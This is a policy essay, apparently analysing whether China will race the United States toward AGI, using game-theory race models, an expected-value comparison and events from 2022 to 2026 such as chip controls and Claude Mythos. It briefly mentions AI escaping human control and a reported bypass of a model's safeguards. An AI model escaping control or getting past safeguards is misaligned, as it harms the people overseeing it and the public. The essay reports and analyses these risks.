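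Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when defence was easier than attack, and when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the weapons hard to tell apart, since the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or exploit it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. The two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead.

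Scholars disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and his co-authors report fears that it could locate an enemy's missile submarines or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a country with nuclear weapons, such as China, could come second in a race to AGI and still be safe from conquest.

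Jervis also found cooperation more likely when both sides would suffer badly without it and each expects the other to cooperate. Losing control of AGI would hurt both countries, so a leader who takes that risk seriously has a reason to hold back, but only if he thinks the other side will too.

In the cycle of mutual fear, known as the spiral model, threats are a mistake because they frighten a state that only wanted to be safe. Jervis contrasted this with a "deterrence model," in which concessions are the mistake because they convince an aggressive state that its rival is weak. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a policy that works in one of these situations may make the other worse. Beijing has to guess which one it is in. If the Americans restrict chips because they are afraid, Chinese restraint might calm them, but if they mean to hold China back whatever it does, restraint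 only wastes time. A Chinese hawk would make roughly the second argument to Xi.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to safety once a race has started. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a small *µ* lets a team win by taking fewer precautions.

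A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and *µ* and *e* both equal 1. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, which adds 0.01 to its expected value. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which subtracts 0.005. The team gains more than it loses by making the cut, so the other team makes it too.

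The teams keep cutting safety until further cuts no longer raise their expected payoffs. Winning is worth less as safety falls, because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. With *n* teams, they stop at *s = µ/(en)*, which is 0.5 here. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team still has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

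The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity always makes the teams safer. More surprisingly, they are safest when they know nothing about either team's strength. A team that knows it is weak will take desperate risks. When both teams know each other's strength as well as their own, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is, so a narrow gap is much more dangerous than a wide one. But at an enmity of 0.5, two teams with this full knowledge are still safer than two that know only their own strength.

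Every team in the model is already racing, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would enter the race. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down later. The model is most useful for showing how much the danger depends on enmity, which is close to the belief that coming second would do lasting harm. If Chinese hawks raised Xi's estimate of that harm, they would make a race more likely and more dangerous.

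Newer models let the players change speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. The firms are more likely to hold back if the danger is high, safety knowledge improves quickly and they care about the distant future. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

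These models also cast doubt on the idea that ignorance is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on this kind of game, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The likely reason is that no firm wants to wait for a rival that may be secretly speeding ahead. Ignorance may still reduce risk-taking among teams that are certain to race, but it makes an agreement not to race harder to keep.

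A related dispute is over what kind of game the two governments are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both would rather hold back, and they race only because they don't trust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes recent work that treats superintelligence as a trust dilemma, because a race could end in war or loss of control. If that is right, reassurance might be enough to prevent a race, which it can't do in a prisoner's dilemma. But the argument holds only if leaders believe in those dangers. A leader who thinks superintelligence is safe, and that whoever gets it first will dominate, is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

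Many of these models also assume evenly matched players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, lists this assumption among its limitations. China has much less compute than the United States, so its leaders face a different choice.

### The choice for the country that is behind

A country that is behind can try hard to catch up, or it can let its companies cheaply copy what works while the leader pays for the failed experiments. A commentary from the Lowy Institute suggests that Chinese labs could follow closely unless the first country to reach AGI gained an immediately decisive advantage.

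China can also negotiate, though it may have little to offer. The Americans would value China's promise not to race less if they thought China would lose anyway, so a hawk could defend a big push as a way to get a better deal. Some cooperation doesn't depend on bargaining strength. Rendall and his co-authors recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its bombs.

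Theft and sabotage are the remaining options. Theft is cheap, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. Sabotage is much more dangerous. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are unlikely to take that risk over something most policymakers would dismiss as science fiction. Leaders might take it if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

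A country can combine several of these, but the decision that matters most for Chinese policy is between a big push and following cheaply. It depends on six quantities:

- *a* is the chance that AGI arrives during the period the leader is planning for.
- *p* is the chance of catching up in time with a big push.
- *q* is the chance of catching up in time by following cheaply.
- *V* is the value of catching up.
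- *L* is the loss if the rival gets there first.
- *C* is the extra cost of the push, including the harm to companies and industries that lose their chips.

The expected value of each choice is then:

- Big push: *a × [pV − (1 − p)L] − C*
- Following cheaply: *a × [qV − (1 − q)L]*

The push is therefore better when *a × (p − q) × (V + L)* is greater than *C*.

These numbers are invented and only show how the comparison works. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive, a push has a 30% chance of catching up, and following has a 10% chance. Catching up is worth 100, coming second is worth −20, and the push itself subtracts 40.

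| What the leader believes | Benefit of pushing | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting numbers | 0.2 × 120 = 24 | 40 | Follow |
| Coming second would be ruinous (*L* = 200) | 0.2 × 300 = 60 | 40 | Push |
| The state can speed things up greatly (*p* = 50%, *L* = 20) | 0.4 × 120 = 48 | 40 | Push |
| Coming second would be ruinous, but AGI has only a 50% chance of arriving | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 40 | Follow |
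| Coming second would be ruinous, but theft makes following easier (*q* = 25%) | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | 40 | Follow |

If only the loss from coming second changes, the leader switches from following to pushing when *L* passes 100, the point at which he fears defeat as much as he values catching up. When *L* is 200, the push has an expected value of −150 and following has an expected value of −170, so he would order the push even though he expects to end up worse off. This fits the history of Chinese technology programmes, in which fear of falling behind mattered more than hope of prestige.

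In the formula, *a* reflects the belief that AGI is close, *L* the belief that coming second would do lasting harm, and the gap between *p* and *q* the belief that the state could speed things up. A hawk needs the first and third beliefs, because the push has no benefit if *a* is zero or if *p* is no higher than *q*. Even a vivid warning about American superintelligence won't justify a push if Xi thinks that taking over the companies would slow them down. Fear of coming second helps the hawk but isn't necessary, because *L* is added to *V*. A leader who expects to lose little by coming second might still order a push if he values AGI highly and trusts the state to deliver it, as happens in the table when *p* rises to 50%.

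Spying could also weaken the hawks' case. If China could steal the best American models, it would have less reason to pay for its own. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, so theft might also make a big push more effective, as it does in *AI 2027*.

The hawks face a harder problem, because the belief that makes coming second look ruinous also makes winning look dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that sudden, runaway self-improvement would give AI a finish line but leave no time to test and correct it, so the winner would probably lose control. In the invented example, suppose a hurried push adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing 300. The expected cost of the push then rises from 40 to 70, which exceeds its benefit of 60 even when coming second would be ruinous.

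A hawk who relies on the fear of coming second has to describe an AI that improves too fast for China to catch up but slowly enough for the Party to control. This is possible, but it is a much narrower claim than "AI is powerful". He could also argue that the Americans will run the same risk whatever China does, so Chinese restraint wouldn't protect anyone.

The speed of American companies does not settle the question either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can go as fast as possible even when doing so is not in their own interest.

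### Can talk start a race?

No country has ever come second in a race to AGI, so Xi has no precedent for judging how bad it would be. He has to rely on other people's opinions, including the many that Americans have offered.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat such talk as a danger in its own right. They distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race, which include conflict and neglect of safety, and looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. Foreign Affairs (2019) carried a similar warning that the perception of a race would lead countries to rush out unsafe systems.

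Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". But if American leaders act on the story, China may have to respond, which would make the race real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his paper at length.

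He also worries that people who support the same policies may be preparing for different things. Some officials want their country to win superintelligence and a lasting advantage over everyone else. Others think that is fantasy but still want to lead in what they see as an important, ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do. A Chinese official who hears Americans talk about "winning AI" cannot tell from that phrase whether they mean selling more software or ruling the world.

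Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, blames American hawks for creating an AI arms race with China. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The same day, Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". His case about the evidence on China is strong, since little in the public record showed Beijing racing to AGI. But whether American hawks could set off a Chinese programme is a separate question.

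There is a little evidence of how that might happen. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If this is typical, American race talk helps Chinese hawks mainly by undermining their opponents.

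A smaller example comes from *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which describes a discussion on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Many users thought *AI 2027*, an American scenario, was biased against China, and some responded that their government should be tougher on the United States or take Taiwan. These anonymous users don't make Chinese policy, but a scenario meant partly as a warning about a race made at least a few of them keener on confrontation.

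The obvious objection is that the two countries would compete over AI whatever anyone said. AI is useful to armies, spies and manufacturers whether or not anyone calls it a race, and Jervis's dilemma comes from the lack of a world government, not from rhetoric. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes the two superpowers as already in an AI race that hardly anyone controls. The timing also supports the objection, since by Transformer's own account, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, after China had published its plan to lead the world by 2030. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

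The critiques of race talk also share authors. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall's two co-authors had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way.

The reply is convincing about general rivalry, which China and the United States would have had without any talk of a race. It is weaker about a race to AGI. The idea that the first country to reach AGI will rule the world is a theory that nobody can confirm by looking at a data centre, and a government can pick it up from its rival.

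However, American companies and officials have talked about an AI race with China for about nine years, and nothing published up to March 2026 shows that Xi has accepted their theory. Talk alone therefore seems to be a weak cause. It may matter more after a shock, such as an American company announcing that it had built AGI. Chinese officials would then have to decide quickly what this meant, and the explanation they had heard most often from Americans would be that China had lost.

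## Foreign events since 2022 that have strengthened or weakened the hawks

Hawks have had many shocks to cite since October 2022. The United States has cut China off from advanced chips and, for a few weeks, kept its best AI models from all foreigners. An American company has built a model that Chinese officials reportedly see as a weapon. DeepSeek's success also surprised people in China. None of these events is known to have produced a big push toward AGI, but some helped the hawks much more than others.

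### The chip controls of October 2022

The Biden administration imposed its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. ChatGPT was released almost eight weeks later, so China's leaders first saw the controls as a problem about chips rather than AGI. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and in March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

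China's drive for self-sufficiency picked up after the US imposed technology controls, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Chen Yixin still listed American technology controls among the risks of AI in his September 2026 essay, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

Hawks see the US chip export controls as the best evidence that Washington means to hold China back no matter what China does. But the controls also make a big push for AGI harder, because it would need the chips that China can't buy. An official could be furious about the controls and still conclude that China should spend the next ten years on chipmaking machines and leave giant training runs for later. The controls have mostly helped people who think this way.

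### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give the work its highest priority rating. Chinese hawks could cite this as clear evidence that some Americans were pursuing AGI and wanted the state to back it.

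However, the commission can only advise Congress and has urged a harder line on China for more than twenty years, so Chinese officials had good reason to discount its proposal. No senior leader seems to have answered it in public.

The closest thing to a response to the commission's proposal was Ding Xuexiang's warning against reckless competition in Davos two months later. China Daily reports that he also said the purpose of Chinese AI was to transform the economy for the benefit of the Chinese people, and that he didn't want innovation to become "a game for the rich countries alone". Only the timing links his remarks to the proposal. If he was responding to it, the proposal helped the cautious side.

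### DeepSeek's success

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system at a much lower price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Li Qiang that same day and Xi four weeks later, but the meetings did not lead to a national AGI project.

Both hawks and their opponents could use DeepSeek's success to support their case. Hawks could say that China was now close enough to the frontier for a big state push to work. Their opponents could reply that DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund, had got that close without such a push and with fewer chips than its American rivals, so the state should not interfere.

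Xi seems to have leaned towards the second view. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, argues in *China's Mythos Moment* that Xi's earlier crackdown on technology companies taught him that he can't rely on the state for the breakthroughs needed to keep up with the frontier. No document shows Xi drawing that lesson, but he did honour Liang without taking over his company.

DeepSeek's success also gave the government something to guard. At the end of April 2026 it vetoed the $2 billion sale of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, to Meta. Knobloch reports in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* that the government had barred Manus's chief executive and chief researcher from leaving China during the review. A month after the veto, it widened its existing travel restrictions on AI specialists, including executives at Alibaba and DeepSeek. An emergency programme might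 well begin with such restrictions, but security hardliners would want them even without one, and nobody had to give up any chips.

### Claude Mythos, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but refused to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave limited access to a group of mostly American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their own systems first. The scheme later reached institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea but not China.

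Earlier warnings about AGI relied on forecasts, but Mythos already existed, and a bank regulator could understand why it mattered without knowing anything about superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic also reported that some of the model's hacking skills had come from general improvements, not deliberate training. This may be the best argument any American company has given Chinese hawks, because if such skills come with general ability, China has to build frontier models to get them and can't simply order a specialised hacking program. No senior official is known to have made this argument in public.

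The Chinese technology press was surprisingly respectful of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" (反华AI) because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but ChinaTalk found few commentators who loudly doubted the claims. A writer for GeekPark, a site about start-ups, defended the decision to withhold Mythos. A security researcher using the name Wen'an joked that half the people in the profession should "jump into a river", then said it made sense to let big companies check their systems first.

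Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, was gloomier. It imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that paid enough and had the right values. It also called the comforting belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up an "illusory assumption". It argued that these companies had been learning from American models that anyone could use, and that if the best models were no longer on sale, even finding out how they worked would become difficult.

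China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, reacted with the most alarm. They wrote that Chinese security companies were "completely excluded" from Glasswing, even though China's banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run on much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Foreign companies could therefore fix the flaws while Chinese ones were still looking for them.

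This bears on whether coming second would do lasting harm. A leader content to stay six months behind in chatbots might be less willing to spend six months exposed to cyberattacks. IDC's analysts probably exaggerate the exposure, because open-source projects publish their fixes, which Chinese users can install too. Their complaint is also a reason to spend more on cybersecurity, which China could do without trying to build AGI.

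*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) comes closer to what the security establishment may think. Li Yan directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the state security ministry's research institute. Li calls technological independence "a matter of safeguarding fundamental national interests" and praises China's ability to mobilise resources for great undertakings. But Li recommends a Chinese system of AI governance and more multilateral cooperation, rather than the national effort to surpass Mythos that a hawk would demand. Li also denies that China sees itself as a strategic competitor in AI. The article was written in English for foreign readers, so its conciliatory half may not reflect the institute's advice at home.

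### How officials responded to Mythos

In one of the first known Chinese responses, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and they refused, according to a New York Times report summarised in TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, though this was their guess.

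By June, Chinese regulators were studying the danger from Mythos. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026) reports that almost 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on 16 June about what it might do to the financial system. That month Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister at the National Development and Reform Commission, also talked about managing risk, although his commission would probably build the data centres for a big AI push. He told a press conference that China would strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on overseeing AI.

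Reports of greater anxiety in private come from unnamed sources. In July two people told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that the US government might use it against China. Bloomberg reported similar concerns in August. Its sources said that officials saw such models as possible offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use Mythos even for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*.

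The two reports make the anxiety quite credible, though the agencies may have spoken to some of the same people. The sources may also have had a motive, at least in August. Xi was due to visit the United States in September, and appearing worried might have helped Chinese negotiators ask for limits on the model.

Chen said part of this publicly in his essay of 13 September. Martin reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what hackers can do, and warned that such capabilities seriously threatened China's critical infrastructure. Calling American models dangerous by name carries more weight when the minister of state security does it than when a professor does. But Chen didn't accuse anyone of having used either model against China, and the remedies he proposed were mostly restrictions.

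The day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its non-binding AI governance framework, which covers AI agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk. Officials must have started drafting it well before the article, so it wasn't a reply to Chen, but it is typical of what the bureaucracy was producing in the months after Mythos.

Beijing did not retaliate either. Bloomberg's sources said it had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic, but officials were preparing a list of countermeasures, including sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies first. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that sanctions would hardly hurt Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China.

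On the public evidence, Mythos has helped security hardliners more than hawks. It persuaded officials that a frontier model can threaten the state, but there is no sign that it persuaded them to race for AGI. If the government wanted only a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, it could wait for a Chinese company to build one.

### What analysts expected Beijing to do with a Chinese Mythos

That wait might not be long. In June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. In July four people at ChinaTalk estimated what Beijing would do with it. They considered three possibilities:

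- The company releases the model openly, as Chinese companies usually have.
- Ministries and large state companies get it first, trusted private companies later, and the public last, perhaps in a weakened form.
- The state keeps it secret and uses it for its own purposes, including cyberattacks.

Three of the four rated the staged release most likely or tied for most likely, at 45% to 65%, and gave the secret model 10% to 20%. One of them thought open release was just as likely as staged release, because Moonshot had released its powerful Kimi K3 model that month without visible scrutiny.

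Irene Zhang disagreed and put the probability of the secret model at 45%. She pointed out that China's nuclear and satellite programmes were highly classified in their early years. In some ways a model is easier to hide than a factory, since outsiders don't know with much confidence how much compute China has or what its data centres are doing. She thought people would be harder to hide, because China has few star AI researchers, they know each other, and many have lived abroad.

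In the imagined scenario of the secret model, other companies sign over much of their compute to Z.ai, which is close to a big push. But the government in the scenario wants a weapon to use on badly defended countries, not AGI. ChinaTalk's estimates are weak evidence about the chance of a race, because the question was how Beijing would control a model, not whether Beijing would race for a better one. They suggest, though, that people who follow Chinese AI closely expected Mythos to lead to more state control over who can use a model.

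### The order on foreign access, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that the company had just released to the public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company decided it had to switch both models off for everybody. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

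China was part of the reason for the US export controls on Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Unnamed sources also told Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already bypassed the model's safeguards, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

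In theory, the order took nothing away from China, because Anthropic had never offered its models there. Chinese companies treated it as an opportunity. Z.ai released a new open model the following Monday and said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose by more than 30% that day. In the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) called the attempt to restrict AI with export controls "naive and futile". Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, called the order "a great move for China".

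People who think an American restriction is futile, or good for business, are unlikely to demand an emergency programme in response. To them, the obvious move is for Chinese companies to sign up the customers Washington has frightened. That suits people like Di Dongsheng, who want to spread Chinese AI abroad, better than those who want the country's chips in one place.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) is less optimistic, but it gives hawks no more support. It examines an essay that Amodei published the day before the order, in which he predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years and wanted the United States and its allies to lead in AI and tighten chip controls. Chinese hawks could have used the essay to support their case, but the two Fudan scholars explained it mainly by Anthropic's interests. In their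 view, talk of catastrophe would impress investors before a stock-market listing, mandatory testing would burden smaller rivals, and hostility to China might repair the company's relations with President Trump.

Much of the evidence that AGI is near comes from American companies that profit when people believe it, which is a problem for the hawks. Respected Chinese scholars read the companies' warnings as marketing. They may be right about the motives, but that doesn't make Amodei's forecast wrong. As long as they hold this view, an adviser who takes the warnings to Xi risks looking gullible.

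Beijing was meanwhile considering restrictions of its own. Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered closed and open models, including some the companies had not yet released, as Nusca (2026) relays in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*. Officials also discussed bringing the leaking or theft of AI technology under national security law, and new rules on who may finance start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* summarises a later report of a milder version, in which foreigners could still use the best models online but not download them.

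According to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Beijing is considering limits because it watched Washington take control over the release of dangerous models and "wants a similar function". But the American order can't have been the only cause. Chinese legal experts met in May, after Mythos but before the order, to discuss rules for open models, according to Knobloch. Some proposed that developers should keep the most powerful models unpublished or use them only within China, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary.

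Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that such limits could spoil Beijing's offer of cheap, open AI to poorer countries. If the leadership imposes the limits anyway, it will show that it values frontier models more than it used to, but it could still want the models mainly for security.

### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already suggested sanctions against developers caught stealing intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks that month as a standard technique.

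Beijing routinely retaliates in trade disputes when Washington punishes Chinese companies. After the Pentagon put Alibaba and BYD on a list of firms linked to the Chinese military, Beijing imposed export controls on two American rare-earth companies in June, The Next Web reports. But this kind of retaliation targets American companies and doesn't change how China develops AI.

The accusations would matter more if the Americans stopped distillation. China can follow cheaply partly because its companies can learn from American models. Chip controls make both following and a big push less likely to succeed, but losing access to the models would mostly hurt following, which would make a push look better by comparison. Founder Park's article on Mythos had already described how this might happen. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts also expected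 Anthropic's own limits on Fable 5, which predate the government's order, to create new difficulties for Chinese laboratories.

Chinese hawks would find this argument awkward to make, because they would have to tell Xi that the companies he has been honouring depend on American models, just as his diplomats are denying that those companies steal. The Chinese government would also have to believe that the Americans can shut Chinese users out, which they have so far failed to do.

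### American talk of superintelligence

In early September, three researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity within the decade. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under People's Daily, reported the warning to Chinese readers on 10 September. The passage that Cowhig translated includes the researchers' caveat that they saw no imminent danger of this kind and their fear that AI was advancing much faster than expected, but it doesn't suggest that China should hurry.

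ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) connects the warnings with Chinese safety policy, including frameworks from 2024 and 2025 that discuss loss of control and newer rules meant to leave users in charge of AI agents' decisions. Much of this policy came before the researchers spoke, so that part can't be a reaction to them. But a Chinese official who took the warnings seriously already had an approved response, which was more regulation.

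Later that month, after Xi's visit to the United States, the American summary of the summit referred to AI as "super intelligence," the name the Trump administration had adopted for AI in general. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, asked about the phrase, said that Beijing respected the American choice of term and that AI was still developing (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

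The ministry had good reason to be polite the day after a summit, so its answer is weak evidence of Xi's views. It matters more that no senior Chinese leader is known to have responded to American claims that AI is speeding up its own development. Those claims would give the hawks their best reason to fear a permanent American lead.

### Which events move leaders most

Of these foreign events, those that cut off China's access to technology have shifted the most money, but only when China badly needed what it lost. The chip controls strengthened a national campaign that continues four years later. The order on Mythos and Fable took away access that China had never officially had, and the main public reactions were scorn and a search for new customers.

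Officials seem to react fastest to a visible AI capability. Within about five months of the Mythos announcement, regulators had met to discuss it and the minister of state security had named it in print. Fear of the model may not explain all of this reaction, because officials also resented being refused access to it. But a refusal without a new threat, as in June, caused much less alarm.

DeepSeek's success made Chinese tech founders welcome in Beijing and led the state to guard its AI talent more closely. It also gave Xi confidence in the companies, which is a reason to leave them alone. Americans' stated aims have mattered least. The Manhattan Project proposal, Amodei's essay and the talk of superintelligence met with silence, suspicion or polite responses.

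This ranking is based on a handful of events, and the recent ones have had little time to take effect. China's five-year plan, its most important planning document, passed in March 2026, a month before Mythos, so it could not reflect the model. The scientists who proposed the 863 Program wrote to Deng three years after Reagan's Star Wars speech. Scientists could already have sent a similar letter about Mythos, or might not send one until 2029.

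### Do shocks favour hawks?

Since 2022, Beijing has reacted to foreign events less dramatically than in *AI 2027*, where a growing fear of the Americans leads more or less directly to a big push on AI. It answered the chip controls with industrial policy, the response closest to what hawks want. After Mythos, it held seminars, wrote safety guidance and considered limits on foreign access. It also turned to diplomacy. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, the government promised people from developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and study over five years, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

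One could reply that the hawks are winning in secret and that the speeches and training places are for show. Schneider suspects that Xi praised openness in Shanghai to manage foreigners. He compares the speech to the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, where Xi offered himself as a counterweight to American tariffs, though China later used economic coercion against South Korea, Japan and Australia. The comparison is a good reason not to take the Shanghai speech literally, but it isn't evidence of a secret AGI programme.

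Regulation need not rule out a race. ChinaTalk's story of the secret model begins with a routine change to the registration rules, which requires companies to report every major update and give the state access to it. Officials would write such a rule to prevent cyberattacks, but they would also learn which company was ahead and gain a legal way to take control of its best model. The measures that Mythos has encouraged may not amount to a race, but they could make one easier to organise if Xi later decided he wanted one.

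## What holds the leadership back

Many things hold China's leaders back from a big push toward AGI, including the Party's wish to control what chatbots tell people and a shortage of chips. Some of these restraints would probably disappear if hawks could show Xi that an American company was about to build AGI, but others would remain whatever he believed.

### Political control

Companies can't offer a chatbot to the public without registering its AI model with the Cyberspace Administration, and the agency can withhold registration, so it works as a licence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the rules took shape in 2023.

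The rules could have been much stricter. In April 2023 the agency published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and everything their models produced, a standard no developer could meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Baidu, which had released its chatbot to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for changes too. The final version, published in July, adopted many of the suggestions. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

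The agency may have relaxed partly because chatbots threaten censorship less than social media does. If a chatbot produces something forbidden about Tiananmen, only one user sees it, while a social media post can reach millions.

Licensing also restrains AGI development less than it appears to, because the 2023 rules cover only services for the public. A laboratory could train an enormous model for the state without registering it. The rules can delay a company's products, and so reduce the revenue that pays for its research, but they wouldn't stop a programme that Xi had ordered.

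Singer and Sheehan see the softening of the rules as part of a longer pattern. When China's leaders feel technologically behind, they favour growth, and when they feel strong, they tighten control. The study divides AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw China's technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
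| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, or ahead in places | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, binding rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules, more say for economic planners |
| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

In the second period, many in the Party thought China had caught up because its companies dominated the global face recognition market. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the government wrecked the private tutoring industry. When ChatGPT appeared, the leaders realized they had been judging China's progress by the wrong kind of AI.

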